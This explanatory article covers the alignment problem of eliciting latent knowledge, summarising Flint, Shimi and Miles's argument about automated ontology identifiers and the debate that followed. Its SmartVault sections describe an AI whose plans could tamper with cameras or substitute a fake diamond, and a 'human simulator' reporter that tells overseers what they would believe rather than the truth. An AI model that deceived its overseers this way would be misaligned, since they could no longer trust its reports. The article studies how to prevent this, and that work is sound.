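# What an automated ontology identifier would imply: Flint, Shimi and Miles on eliciting latent knowledge

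## What is an automated ontology identifier, and what problem would it solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. The problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot check. An ontology is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to model the world. An automated ontology identifier is a hypothetical method for finding human concepts, such as "the diamond is in the vault", inside an AI's model. The method would learn from examples that people can label with certainty. It would then answer some questions that people cannot, and it would never wrongly answer "yes". In February 2022, three alignment researchers, Alex Flint, Adam Shimi and Robert Miles, defined such a method and asked what would follow if it existed.

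### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. Their running example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate all the actuators, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether forecast footage looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and executes the one whose forecast the second model rates highest.

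The weakness is that the search rewards good footage of the diamond, which a plan could produce without keeping the diamond safe. It could replace the stone with a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a safe room. Many of the plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the owner can judge them only by the footage. Adding more cameras, perhaps watching one another, would help for a while. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor at once. They also think that an owner who keeps adding sensors to protect a diamond from the owner's own security system is already in an unstable position.

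They look inside the predictor instead. If it correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, some part of its computation must reflect the tampering, even though the footage doesn't reveal it. The reporter is a second function, attached to the predictor, that reads this internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. An owner who gets the answer "no" can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

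### Two reporters that agree on every training example

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with questions that people can answer. A weak AI could run the vault using plans, including some clumsy attempts at tampering, that are simple enough for human evaluators to see exactly what happened. The evaluators label these cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels. The hope is that it will still answer honestly when the plans become too hard for people to follow. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the most natural way for the reporter to answer may be to translate that knowledge.

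They then describe how it could fail. Suppose the predictor and the human each model the world as a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilistic dependencies. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have only a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match, which gives what the human *should* believe. Another, the human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person *would* believe based on them.

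Both reporters match every label in the training cases, because the evaluators chose cases in which people are right. The labels therefore don't favor either reporter. The two differ only when a plan can fool a person, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the labels would favor the simulator, since it reproduces human mistakes and the translator does not.

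The mere possibility that training would produce the human simulator counts against the method. Christiano and colleagues run their research as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a situation in which it fails. The situation can be unlikely, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible, and a single failure sends the builder back to start again. They set this strict standard because they fear that a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another. The standard also saves time, because two people with a whiteboard can reject a strategy much faster than they could build and test it.

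### From simulators to ontologies

Better data does not solve the builder's problem. Christiano and colleagues first let a human operator plan the tampering and label the result, so that the labels include facts an onlooker would miss. A reporter can still match those labels by reasoning more thoroughly within the human's own model. Next they let AI assistants extend human understanding, but training a network may uncover regularities faster than anything resembling science can explain them. Finally, they imagine people adopting whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber", and then a person who has adopted it still cannot say whether the diamond is in the room.

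Ontology identification is the task of finding which parts of an AI's model correspond to given human concepts. The standard example is a human who thinks in terms of rigid bodies and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. The human treats "the same chair as a minute ago" as a basic fact, but in the AI's model it has to be some function of an enormous number of particle positions, and somebody has to find that function. Christiano and colleagues use the example because it is clear, and doubt that real mismatches will be so tidy. They worry more about a model whose workings don't resemble anything people would recognize as an abstraction. They were also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty this task accounts for, and said it could be 50% or 5%. The Alignment Research Center nevertheless named the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty when it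 announced the report in *ARC's first technical report*.

Narrow elicitation limits ELK to questions that the human already understands and that would have an unambiguous right answer for someone who knew what had happened. It excludes borderline cases, such as a thief who swaps the diamond's atoms one by one over many years, and it does not require the AI to teach people new concepts.

### Where the thought experiment came from

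In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for algorithms for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions. Flint, Shimi and Miles wrote their post in response to ARC's request for feedback on ontology identification, and an index of forum posts on ELK dates it to 18 February 2022. They described it as early-stage technical work and admitted that their definitions were wordier than necessary.

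It was an open question whether a worst-case solution exists, and Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%. Flint, Shimi and Miles took the opposite approach to the prize entries. They supposed that someone had found a solution, and worked out what else would then have to be true. They hoped to prove that no such solution exists by showing that the consequences were impossible, but they did not find a proof.

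### The definitions

That kind of argument needs an exact statement of what the solution does. The post builds this statement in steps, and the SmartVault can serve as the example throughout.

An *objective question* Q is a question with a YES or NO answer in every case in some set of cases C. "Is the diamond in the vault at the end?" is objective if the designer chooses C carefully. The answer is unclear if a plan grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault, or splits the stone and leaves both halves there, so the authors let the designer exclude such cases or require a more precise question. They assume only that some questions are objective, and don't try to settle which ones are in general.

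A *case* c is one episode in which someone carries out a plan, π, and sensors record what happens. The sensor data are divided into two parts, X and Y, and the predictor is a function that takes X and π and estimates Y. In the SmartVault, X is the footage up to some moment and Y is the footage after it. The data could be divided in other ways, such as with the top half of each frame as X and the bottom half as Y, and these might lead a predictor to learn different things about the same room.

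A *decision boundary* B is the set of cases that get the answer YES. (Elsewhere in machine learning the phrase usually means the line between the YES region and the NO region. Here it means the YES region itself.)

A decision boundary is *conservative* if it never gives a YES when the true answer is NO. Formally, B ⊆ T, where T is the set of cases whose true answer is YES. Wrong NO answers are acceptable because the reporter is meant to help someone decide whether to execute a plan whose consequences they do not understand. A wrong NO leads them to reject a good plan, which is safer than executing a bad one because of a wrong YES.

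The *easy set* E is a set of cases that humans can label without error and can recognize as belonging to the set. It may be much smaller than the set of all cases people could label correctly. In the SmartVault, for example, E could contain the plans that use only one actuator. Anyone can count actuators, and the authors suppose that people can always tell what happened to the diamond when a plan uses only one.

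A decision boundary is *helpful* relative to E if it answers YES to at least one case outside E. In the vault example, one correct YES to a plan with two actuators would meet this requirement, provided the reporter is also conservative.

The *program trace* Z is the record of intermediate values that the predictor computes on a case. For a neural network it could be the activation of every neuron, and for an ordinary program the value of every variable after each step. The trace also includes X, Y and π. Flint, Shimi and Miles assume a deterministic predictor, so each case has one trace.

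A predictor does *useful computation* for Q, relative to E, if some simple function of Z is both conservative and helpful. The paper's candidate function for the SmartVault averages neurons 137 and 199 in a recurrent neural network and answers YES if they were active when the network produced its final output. This rule is not conservative if the neurons are ever active when the diamond is gone, and it is not helpful if they are active only for one-actuator plans. Nobody could check every possible case in practice, because that would require true answers to the cases people cannot label. The definition requires only that a suitable function exist, and the identifier has to find it.

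An *automated ontology identifier*, finally, is a method that takes

- a finite set of correctly labeled cases from E, and
- a predictor that does useful computation for Q relative to E,

and always finds a reporter that is conservative and helpful. In symbols, the reporter's decision boundary B must satisfy B ⊆ T and B ⊄ E.

We can now sort several reporters from earlier in the story by these two tests, assuming that some plans outside the easy set would fool a human and that others leave the diamond safe in a way a human can see.

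| Reporter for the SmartVault | Conservative? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers NO to everything | Yes | No |
| Gives the human label for one-actuator plans and NO to the rest | Yes | No |
| Answers at random | No | Almost certainly |
| Human simulator | No, it answers YES to a convincing fake | Yes |
| Direct translator | Yes, wherever the predictor is accurate | Yes |

The qualification in the last row is needed because a perfect translation of a mistaken forecast is still mistaken. Flint, Shimi and Miles therefore allow questions of the form "if the predictor is perfectly accurate in this case, is the diamond in the vault?"

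In their other example, the predictor translates Hungarian essays into English, and the question is whether an essay is about astrology. The easy set contains essays that use only child-level vocabulary. An essay can be about astrology without using the word, so the hope is that the translator's internal values track the topic.

### Why the definition asks for two guarantees and makes one assumption

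Either guarantee alone would be trivial to meet. An identifier could meet the generalization guarantee by returning random answers, since some would be a YES outside the easy set. It could meet the safety guarantee by memorizing its labels and refusing everything else, but then people would learn nothing new from it. Meeting both is much harder than meeting the usual aim in statistical learning, where a classifier that errs on a small fraction of new cases may be a success. Flint, Shimi and Miles suspected that their argument would still hold with a considerably weaker safety guarantee.

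The assumption about useful computation, by contrast, makes the identifier's job easier. A predictor could in principle be a giant lookup table, with an entry for every input and no intermediate value that corresponds to a diamond. It would be unfair to expect any method to find the concept there. Flint, Shimi and Miles were looking for an impossibility result and wanted to rule out only methods that had been given every reasonable advantage, so they assumed a predictor in which a suitable rule exists. They left it as an empirical question whether anyone can train such predictors or recognize one. The assumption places an odd demand on training, because the predictor must now compute intermediate values of the right kind as well as forecast well.

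How odd this would be depends on what "simple" means, which the post leaves undefined. If any computable function counts as simple, a predictor can easily qualify as doing useful computation, because the function could ignore most of the trace and do the hard reasoning itself. The identifier must then search an enormous space for a rule that is never wrongly positive, and it is hard to believe that any method could do so reliably. The search becomes manageable under a stricter definition, such as a circuit of fixed size whatever the question, but the predictor may then not qualify. Christiano and colleagues had met the same difficulty when they tried to favor the direct translator by penalizing complexity. As more layers separate the human's concepts from the AI's (rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields), the translator may have to grow, with no obvious limit. A strict bound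 would rule such a translator out. The predictor might then fail to count as doing useful computation, in which case the identifier would not have to answer. Flint, Shimi and Miles could leave "simple" undefined because their argument does not depend on the definition.

Their definition also differs from ARC's statement of the problem. ARC wanted a reporter that uses little extra computation and does not give an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. The 2022 definition sets no limit on computation, and it is stricter because it judges a YES against the truth instead of against what the predictor knows. But it requires far less coverage. ARC hoped for honest answers to every straightforward question, whereas an automated ontology identifier only has to get one case right that people could not have labeled, although that one case is enough to enlarge the easy set and run the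 identifier again.

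## How could one extra correct answer lead to an oracle for every case?

Flint, Shimi and Miles argued that one correct YES outside the easy set could lead to an oracle, which here means a procedure that answers the question correctly in every case in C. A YES from a conservative reporter is always correct, so it can serve as a training label. Whoever runs the identifier can add the new case to the easy set, run the identifier again and get at least one more correct YES. If this never stalls, it ends in an oracle. The only human input would be a finite set of labels on cases that people found easy.

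### One round of the iteration

Call the starting easy set E₀, and let B₀ be the cases in it that people labeled YES. A round has four steps.

1. Train a predictor that does useful computation relative to E₀ and run the identifier on it, with labels from E₀. The result is a reporter whose decision boundary, B₁, is conservative and helpful.
2. Combine the two boundaries into B₀ ∪ B₁, which answers YES whenever either of them does.
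3. Add the new YES cases to the easy set, which becomes E₁ = E₀ ∪ B₁.
4. Draw training cases from E₁, train a new predictor and run the identifier again.

Combining the boundaries is safe because both lie inside T, the set of cases whose true answer is YES, so their union does too. The new labels are free of error for the same reason. Combining reporters that are only accurate on average would not be safe, because it would also combine their mistakes. E₁ still qualifies as an easy set because anyone can check whether a case belongs to it by counting actuators or running the reporter. It is larger than E₀ because B₁ is helpful.

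The last step calls for a new predictor because the identifier is required to succeed only if the predictor does useful computation relative to the current easy set, and the old predictor may not do so now that the set has grown. Flint, Shimi and Miles suggested adding sensors, trying other architectures, or dividing the recordings differently, for example by training a predictor to guess the plan from the whole video. Each round adds a predictor and its reporter to an ensemble that answers YES if any of these pairs does.

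### The fixed-point claim

A fixed point of this process is a state to which another round adds nothing. The post's central claim is that a fixed point answers every case correctly if, for every easy set E that contains E₀ but not all of C, someone can find a predictor that does useful computation relative to E.

Given a useful predictor, the identifier must produce at least one new case, so E stops growing only when nobody can find such a predictor. By the hypothesis, this happens only if E does not contain E₀ or if E is all of C. E started as E₀ and only grew, so it contains E₀. It must therefore be all of C, which means every case has a correct label.

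The claim describes what a fixed point would be like but doesn't establish that the iteration reaches one. The authors said they did not know whether anyone could prove that it does.

### An example with 12 cases

Suppose C has 12 cases. The easy set contains two YES cases and two NO cases, and the other eight are six YES cases and two NO cases. Each round adds at least one of those six YES cases, so the iteration collects them all in at most six rounds.

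At that point the easy set has 10 cases, and it will never reach 12 because only YES cases can enter it. A reporter's NO may be wrong, so it cannot serve as a label. Yet the hypothesis requires a useful predictor for this easy set too, because it doesn't contain all 12 cases. That predictor would have to let a reporter correctly answer YES on one of the two remaining cases, but the true answer to both is NO. The hypothesis is therefore false in this example, and in any other where C contains even one NO case outside the initial easy set, because E could be everything except that case. Read literally, the claim applies only to questions whose answer is YES everywhere outside the easy set. For the vault, this would mean that every complicated plan keeps the diamond safe, so the owner would not need a reporter.

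We can fix this by requiring the hypothesis to hold only until E contains every YES case. The same proof then shows that a fixed point includes all of T. In the example, the ensemble answers YES to all eight YES cases and NO, by default, to everything else. It is therefore correct in all 12 cases, including the two that never enter the easy set.

The repaired version has no signal that the process has finished. Until the last YES case has been found, a NO may only mean that no reporter has reached that case yet. Someone who fails to find another useful predictor cannot tell whether none exists or the search was poor. Running the scheme on the opposite question, "Is the diamond missing from the vault?", could label the two remaining cases, but it would need its own supply of useful predictors.

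### Infinitely many cases

With finitely many cases the iteration has to stop, because each round uses up at least one of them. A commenter on the post showed what can go wrong with infinitely many. In the commenter's example, the easy set consists of the Hungarian essays that use simple vocabulary and fall below a length limit of about 100,000 characters. Spaces at the end don't change what an essay is about, so a reporter can handle an essay that ends in a space by deleting the space and judging the rest. One round adds essays that are one character too long and end in a space, the next adds essays that are two characters too long and end in two spaces, and so on. Every round makes progress and no YES is wrong, but the whole infinite sequence amounts to a reporter that strips the trailing spaces and then consults the original easy set, so it never reaches an essay with a difficult word.

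This is consistent with the fixed-point claim, because the limit of the sequence is not a fixed point and another run of the identifier could improve on it. But it means that endless progress need not lead to an oracle. The authors agreed. They suggested putting a measure on the cases, which assigns a size to each set of them, and requiring every round to solve a fixed share of those that remain. Since only YES cases enter the easy set, this has to mean a share of the remaining YES cases. At 10% a round, less than 1% would be left after 44 rounds. The authors acknowledged that this is a much stronger guarantee than one new case per round. The surprising original result, that a single extra answer is enough, holds only for finite sets of cases.

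Even a finite set of cases can be too large to work through. Another commenter considered a vault with 500 on-off actuators, which have 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of settings. If half of them are safe and each round adds one, the iteration takes about 2⁴⁹⁹ rounds, but there has been time for perhaps 2³⁹⁹ operations since the big bang. The authors replied that the extrapolation would still be possible in principle, and that this possibility was what they found hard to believe. That is a fair answer if the puzzle concerns information, because if a finite set of easy labels settles every other case, it does so however long the calculation takes.

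### Errors that accumulate

Commenters also doubted that any reporter could be certain of a YES. Suppose instead that each round has a 99% chance of adding no wrong YES, independently of the others. The chance of adding none in 100 rounds is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each round would have to be 99.99% reliable. One commenter's larger example has 20 on-off actuators, half a million safe settings, one new case per round and one mistake in every 1,024 decisions. The chance of finishing without a mistake is about 10⁻²²³.

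A mistake does more harm here than in an ordinary classifier, because it enters the training data as if it were correct. The identifier's guarantee depends on error-free labels, so the guarantee no longer holds after the first wrong YES.

Flint, Shimi and Miles proposed to recover the lost reliability by training several pairs of predictor and reporter on the same initial data and accepting a YES only if all the reporters give it. If two reporters each give a wrong YES in 1% of cases, and their errors are independent, both give a wrong YES in only 0.01%. To make the errors independent, each pair could use a different sensor, such as a camera, a microphone or lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

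A commenter replied with a counterexample. The cases are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the true answer is YES up to 0.5. Every reporter wrongly answers YES between 0.50 and 0.51, which is 1% of the cases. Below 0.5, each reporter answers at random, independently of the others. No two reporters are alike, but requiring them to agree removes none of these wrong YES answers, because every reporter gives them.

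Requiring reporters to agree removes correct answers. With fair coins, a single reporter gives a correct YES in about 25% of all cases, while six reporters agree on a correct YES in only about 0.8%. The errors they share still cover 1% of cases, so more than half of the remaining YES answers are wrong.

Different sensors would help only if they failed in different cases. The commenter pointed out that all sensors record a world with the same physics. A good enough replica could fool a camera and a lidar together. The authors accepted that absolute accuracy was too much to expect and that they would probably have to weaken the safety guarantee, but they gave no argument that a weaker guarantee would hold over many rounds.

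### Whether iteration can create evidence

Some commenters thought the iteration could not work, because it seems to get information from nowhere. Suppose a reporter is 99% sure that the answer to a new case is YES. Adding the case to the training data marked "99% sure" provides no new information, because the original labels already implied that verdict, while adding it as a plain YES treats the answer as certain without any new evidence.

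The argument also has a Bayesian form. Someone who has updated perfectly on the original labels has a probability for every rule that might be the true one. Generating new examples from those probabilities cannot improve them, because of the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's present probability must equal the probability they expect, on average, to hold after seeing new data.

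The authors agreed that no method can beat a perfect Bayesian update, and they also felt that iteration shouldn't work. But they thought the question was still open, because nobody knows how much the original labels imply. The iteration might be a slow way of working out what a perfect reasoner would conclude at once. In a sudoku, similarly, the printed digits determine the whole grid, and each digit the solver fills in makes the next one easier to find without adding information. The commenter answered that an ordinary classifier, trained once on the original labels, should then do just as well. That doesn't follow, because the data can imply a conclusion that is too hard to reach in one step.

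The objection also leaves out a source of evidence. Each round trains a new predictor, perhaps on recordings from new sensors, and these recordings contain information about how the world works. But they do not show which pattern in the predictor corresponds to the word "diamond". Only the labels can show that, and no person checks any new labels after the start.

### The supply of useful predictors

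Besides an identifier, each step of the iteration needs a predictor that does useful computation. One commenter argued that assuming these predictors exist is the main source of the surprising result. If there is one for every easy set along the way, then the easy cases and the training setup must already contain the answers to all the other cases.

The iteration could also stop because useful predictors run out. The authors did not address this possibility when another commenter asked why a reporter couldn't answer the easy questions and a few hard ones, and go no further. They replied that the commenter would have to deny that the question has true answers, that the identifier generalizes, or that it is conservative. But in the example with 12 cases, the identifier might find one new YES, bringing the easy set to five cases. If no predictor anyone can train does useful computation relative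 to those five, the iteration stops there. The identifier has broken neither guarantee, because it has to generalize only when someone supplies a suitable predictor. An automated ontology identifier could therefore exist without leading to an oracle.

Flint, Shimi and Miles said they had no theory of when predictors do useful computation. They thought it would be rather surprising if, at some point, cases remained unsolved but no prediction task produced the knowledge needed to solve even one of them. But this seems quite possible, because training rewards a predictor for forecasting recordings. If a diamond and a replica would lead to identical recordings, computing which of them is in the vault does not improve the forecast. Better sensors would reveal more differences, but some might still leave no trace in any recording.

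### Two worlds with the same easy labels

The commenter who brought up trailing spaces advised replacing the iteration with a more direct argument. It would describe two possible worlds in which every easy case has the same label but some harder case has different answers. A method that uses only information common to both worlds cannot safely answer YES to that harder case.

Another commenter wrote out a proof of this kind for a system with four possible states, three of them known to be safe. A perfect method must add the fourth state if it is safe and stop if it is not, but the method receives the same input in both cases. This proof leaves out the program trace, which an identifier is supposed to use, but the argument still works with the trace included.

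Suppose the vault's sensors register only the weight on the pedestal and the glitter of a cut stone. In the predictor, neuron 137 is active when there is weight, and neuron 199 is active when there is glitter. Among the one-actuator plans, the diamond is present exactly when both neurons are active, and absent when neither is. Some complicated plans produce weight without glitter, and others produce glitter without weight, but none of these plans produces both. The owner doesn't know what all the actuators do, so the same plans could have different effects in different worlds.

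| Outside the easy set | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, no glitter (neuron 137 active) | A cloth covers the diamond: YES | A rock has replaced the diamond: NO |
| Glitter, no weight (neuron 199 active) | A projector shows an image of the diamond: NO | The diamond hangs from a thread: YES |
| Neither | The diamond is gone: NO | The diamond is gone: NO |

The predictor does useful computation in both worlds, because a very simple function, one that reads a single neuron, gives a conservative and helpful rule in each. It reads neuron 137 in world A and neuron 199 in world B. The identifier receives the same labels and the same predictor in both worlds, so it has no basis for returning different reporters. To be helpful, the reporter must answer YES to some case outside the easy set. That answer is wrong in world B if the case has weight without glitter, in world A if it has glitter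 without weight, and in both if it has neither. So no identifier can guarantee a conservative and helpful reporter in both worlds.

This is the kind of impossibility proof Flint, Shimi and Miles were looking for, provided the guarantees are supposed to cover both worlds. A defender of automated identification has to explain what rules out one of those worlds. One could require, for example, that the simplest rule that fits the easy labels is always the right one. That would exclude a predictor with two equally simple candidates, but it would also shift much of the difficulty from the identifier to training the predictor.

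The authors replied that the argument seems to rule out ordinary learning as well. The labels on a set of cat and dog photos always fit some other question too, yet classifiers learn to tell cats from dogs.

But ordinary learning tolerates some mistakes, and people typically test a classifier on photos from the same source as the training photos. Suppose that two features disagree on 5% of the photos in that source. A random sample of 200 training photos would have only about a 1 in 28,000 chance of containing no disagreements. If the features agree throughout the sample, they very probably agree on nearly all new photos too, and it hardly matters which one the classifier has learned. In the vault, the labels come only from the easy set and the neurons disagree only outside it, so even a million more easy labels would not reveal the difference. Flint, Shimi and Miles drew the same distinction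 in an appendix, writing that an impossibility result for identifiers would not make statistical learning impossible, because learning does not need the safety guarantee.

They also pointed out that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples and can become confident that they have understood. But they start with similar senses and lives, which rule out many rival meanings before the first example. People also sometimes misunderstand one another, so their success doesn't show how to guarantee that a wrong YES never occurs.

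A later theorem, in Friedl, Ward and colleagues' *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), has a similar structure. The paper models training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how the facts of an environment, a system's decisions and its rewards depend on one another. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's correct labels. Predicting the truth and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward during training. The two predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

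Friedl and colleagues proved that perfect feedback in training does not guarantee an honest system if the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere. A training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may instead produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that is optimal under all conditions will be a simulator. Wrong YES answers that enter the iteration's training data could create the same problem.

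Their theorem varies what the system has learned while keeping the world fixed, whereas the two-neuron argument varies the world for a fixed predictor. The theorem covers only training that depends on a system's behavior, so it does not apply to an identifier that reads the program trace. It also assumes that the system and its developers model the world with the same variables, so it leaves out the mismatch between ontologies that an identifier is meant to overcome.

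## Why would such an oracle need to know human values?

The iteration uses only factual questions, and nobody labels a plan as good or bad. Flint, Shimi and Miles still argued that an oracle that works in every case would need a close understanding of human values, because people rely on their values to decide how an old concept applies to a new situation. This half of their argument is informal.

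### How people revise their concepts

A mind is much smaller than the world, so it tracks only a few of the world's features. Good concepts help people predict what will happen because they follow real divisions in the world, but there are more of these divisions than anyone can track. When an unfamiliar situation forces people to revise a concept, several revisions may fit the facts equally well, and people choose among them according to their goals.

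In the post's example, participants at a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots for legal and practical reasons. Whether a pilot held a license was a plain matter of fact. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The group could have counted the visitor as licensed if the purpose of the distinction was to keep beginners from flying, or as unlicensed if it was to obey the law. They settled the question easily, but they could not have done so just by learning more facts about the visitor.

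They might have avoided the choice by listing the visitor's training and documents instead of asking whether the word "licensed" applied. Flint, Shimi and Miles agreed that breaking a concept into more basic ones often helps. But nobody knows how to keep going until the only terms left are ones that never need revision. They cited the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to express all of science and philosophy in terms of precise sensory experience and found it very hard.

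Miles had made the central claim in a short earlier post, *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*. ELK appeals partly because designers seem able to leave values out. The system learns human concepts and reports the facts about a plan, and people judge the plan by their own values. Miles objected that a complicated plan may lead to situations in which the concepts break down. Even perfect knowledge of how people use a concept today would not show how they will extend it, because that depends on values, which the designers kept out of the dataset.

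### Extending without limit or knowing when to stop

Suppose the iteration reaches a situation where people would want to revise their concept of a diamond. If the identifier continues, it has to choose a revision before people have considered one, and it needs to know their goals to choose one they would accept. If it stops, it has to recognize that people would want a revision. Flint, Shimi and Miles argued that recognizing this also requires knowledge of values, since people have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals. Either way, the identifier would need information that the factual labels do not contain. They concluded that automated identification from a narrow dataset is probably impossible.

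A designer could fix a limit in advance, such as "no plans with more than ten actuators". Flint, Shimi and Miles rejected this because the safety guarantee is supposed to come from the method. If the method is safe, it should stay safe in unfamiliar cases without the limit, which brings back the puzzle of why an identifier would stop by itself even when the program trace contains an excellent candidate for the concept.

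That is a good reply to anyone who promises a method for every set of cases, but a weaker one to a designer who promises safety only below the limit. This designer must still show that every case below the limit is familiar enough. Counting actuators doesn't show that, because a plan with three actuators could do something stranger than a plan with ten.

In the comments, Flint gave the example of a robot that is to operate on a pet dog. One possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Many biological molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, a property called chirality, and a mirrored dog would have the wrong forms for life on Earth. Flint supposed that it would seem perfectly healthy and then starve, because it couldn't digest any available food. An owner who had never heard of chirality would find nothing wrong, even in an autopsy. Nobody would mind,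 however, if a plan mirrored the diamond in the vault.

Moving or rotating a dog is also harmless. Flint therefore thought an identifier would have to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to tell which transformations are harmless. A special rule against mirroring would handle that case but not others like it.

Physics accounts for part of the difference. A diamond's crystal lattice is its own mirror image, so mirroring leaves it unchanged, while most of the important molecules in a dog differ from their mirror images. A predictor that modeled the chemistry well could forecast the dog's death without information about values. Values matter when someone has to decide whether a dog with sound organs and nothing to eat counts as healthy. Flint acknowledged that anyone who thought to ask an ordinary factual question, whether the dog will be able to eat, would expose the plan.

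### Whether the argument brings back excluded cases

One commenter objected that the set of cases, C, changes during the argument. At the start, C contains only cases where the question has a clear answer, but the argument about values concerns cases where the question's meaning is no longer clear. The oracle never has to answer the question in those cases if C excludes them, but if C includes them, the fixed-point claim requires useful predictors for them too. That is a much stronger assumption, so the strange conclusion is unsurprising.

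In the commenter's example, a plan makes it unclear what counts as "the vault". To answer sensibly, the identifier might have to work out that the owner really wants to know whether they will be able to spend the diamond. Working that out would require knowledge of values, but such a case should not have been in C.

The objection is logically correct, because an oracle for C need not be an oracle for everything. In practice, though, the AI searches through whatever plans it can find, including plans outside C, where the guarantee does not apply. The owner often cannot tell whether a complicated plan belongs to C, since that depends on what the plan does, so something still has to prevent a YES in those cases.

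Another commenter proposed a reporter that recognizes the easy cases, solves some of the clear hard ones and answers "ambiguous" to the rest. To make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano, a planner can steer toward a future in which this is obvious, without having to decide whether each possible arrangement of molecules is a person. The authors had argued earlier in the exchange that safety cannot be guaranteed without true answers, but this objection applies only to cases that have no true answer, which the planner can avoid. Their stronger reply is that a reporter needs to understand values to know which cases are ambiguous, which is the second half of the dilemma.

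### Whether a cautious test would be enough

How much the oracle needs to understand depends on how accurately it has to separate cases where the question has a clear answer from cases where it doesn't. To separate them exactly, it would have to find every point at which people would want to revise the concept, and that may well take detailed knowledge of their values.

A conservative reporter is allowed to answer NO even in clear cases, so instead of an exact test it needs only a set S inside K that contains at least one YES case outside the easy set. Flint, Shimi and Miles gave reasons to think that finding K requires a close understanding of human values, but no separate argument that finding a smaller S does.

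One commenter suggested that some extensions are plainly safe, such as anything that follows logically from the labels. The iteration would then stop at a set smaller than C. This is a reasonable account of how to stop cautiously, but the labels imply very little by themselves. "Plan 12 leaves the diamond in the vault" implies nothing about plan 13 without a rule that connects the two plans, and someone needs a reason to trust that rule. For the Hungarian essays with trailing spaces, the rule was that spaces do not change the topic.

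The same commenter thought that the easy labels might contain enough information about values to show when to stop. The labels do show which differences people ignore. If people label dogs that are sitting, running or rolling over as healthy, that is evidence that a dog's position does not affect its health. A cautious reporter could accept rotation and reject mirroring simply because rotated dogs are common in the data and mirrored dogs are absent. It would also answer NO for the mirrored diamond, but a wrong NO is allowed. Flint's pair of examples is therefore much harder for an exact test than for a cautious one.

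Every plan outside the easy set is new in some respect, so a reporter that rejects everything new has only memorized its labels. The designer must still decide which kinds of novelty are harmless. It also matters where the reporter looks for novelty. A mirrored dog would look ordinary on camera, so the reporter would have to detect the trouble in the program trace, as researchers later tried to do with mechanistic anomaly detection.

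### Why narrow elicitation might be enough

Christiano and colleagues had already argued that people might not need answers in unclear cases. If the world is going well, it should be clear that people are alive and healthy, so if that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong. As long as AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

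In the report's sketch of how this could work, a person uses ELK to judge what would happen to them over the next 24 hours or so, and chooses which future version of themselves should make further decisions. That version has had time to learn, and chooses the next one. Each step needs only judgments that the person can already make. If this works, it answers much of the paraglider argument, because people would still revise their concepts according to their values, but the reporter would not have to do it for them.

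Christiano and colleagues use the example of a strawberry to show how someone could manage without an exact definition. Suppose a person asks an AI to create a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry is unclear, so they proposed asking why the object looks like a strawberry, and did not require ELK to answer whether it really is one. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If the AI assembled the object by methods people cannot understand, it might only be able to answer that something they cannot understand had happened. That answer would still distinguish the object from an ordinary strawberry.

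Asking a similar question could reveal the problem with the mirrored dog. After ordinary surgery, a dog looks healthy because its tissues have healed and its body works as it did before. An owner who accepted only that explanation could reject the mirroring plan without knowing anything about chirality. The owner would also reject a plan that mirrored the diamond, even though that plan is acceptable.

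Christiano and colleagues described dangers that such questions would miss. For example, a small change in the atmosphere might have no obvious effect at first but slowly damage people's reasoning. They suggested that people keep living, where possible, in the conditions they are adapted to. This is another cautious rule that doesn't require anyone to understand the harm.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to handle. In one example, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer would notice nothing wrong at any stage. Christiano and colleagues hoped to detect such cases by comparing many futures that look equally good to the viewer today, since the viewer would care about paperclips in very few of them. They were unsure whether this would work. The comparison would also require answers about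 events that never happen, which ELK might not provide.

### What the predictor may have learned about people

Flint, Shimi and Miles asked where a successful identifier could have got its information about human values. They ruled out the labels, but the identifier also receives the predictor. A predictor trained on large amounts of human writing or video may have learned how people extend their concepts, because this helps to forecast what they will say and do. The identifier could therefore use information already in the predictor to produce a result that reflects human values.

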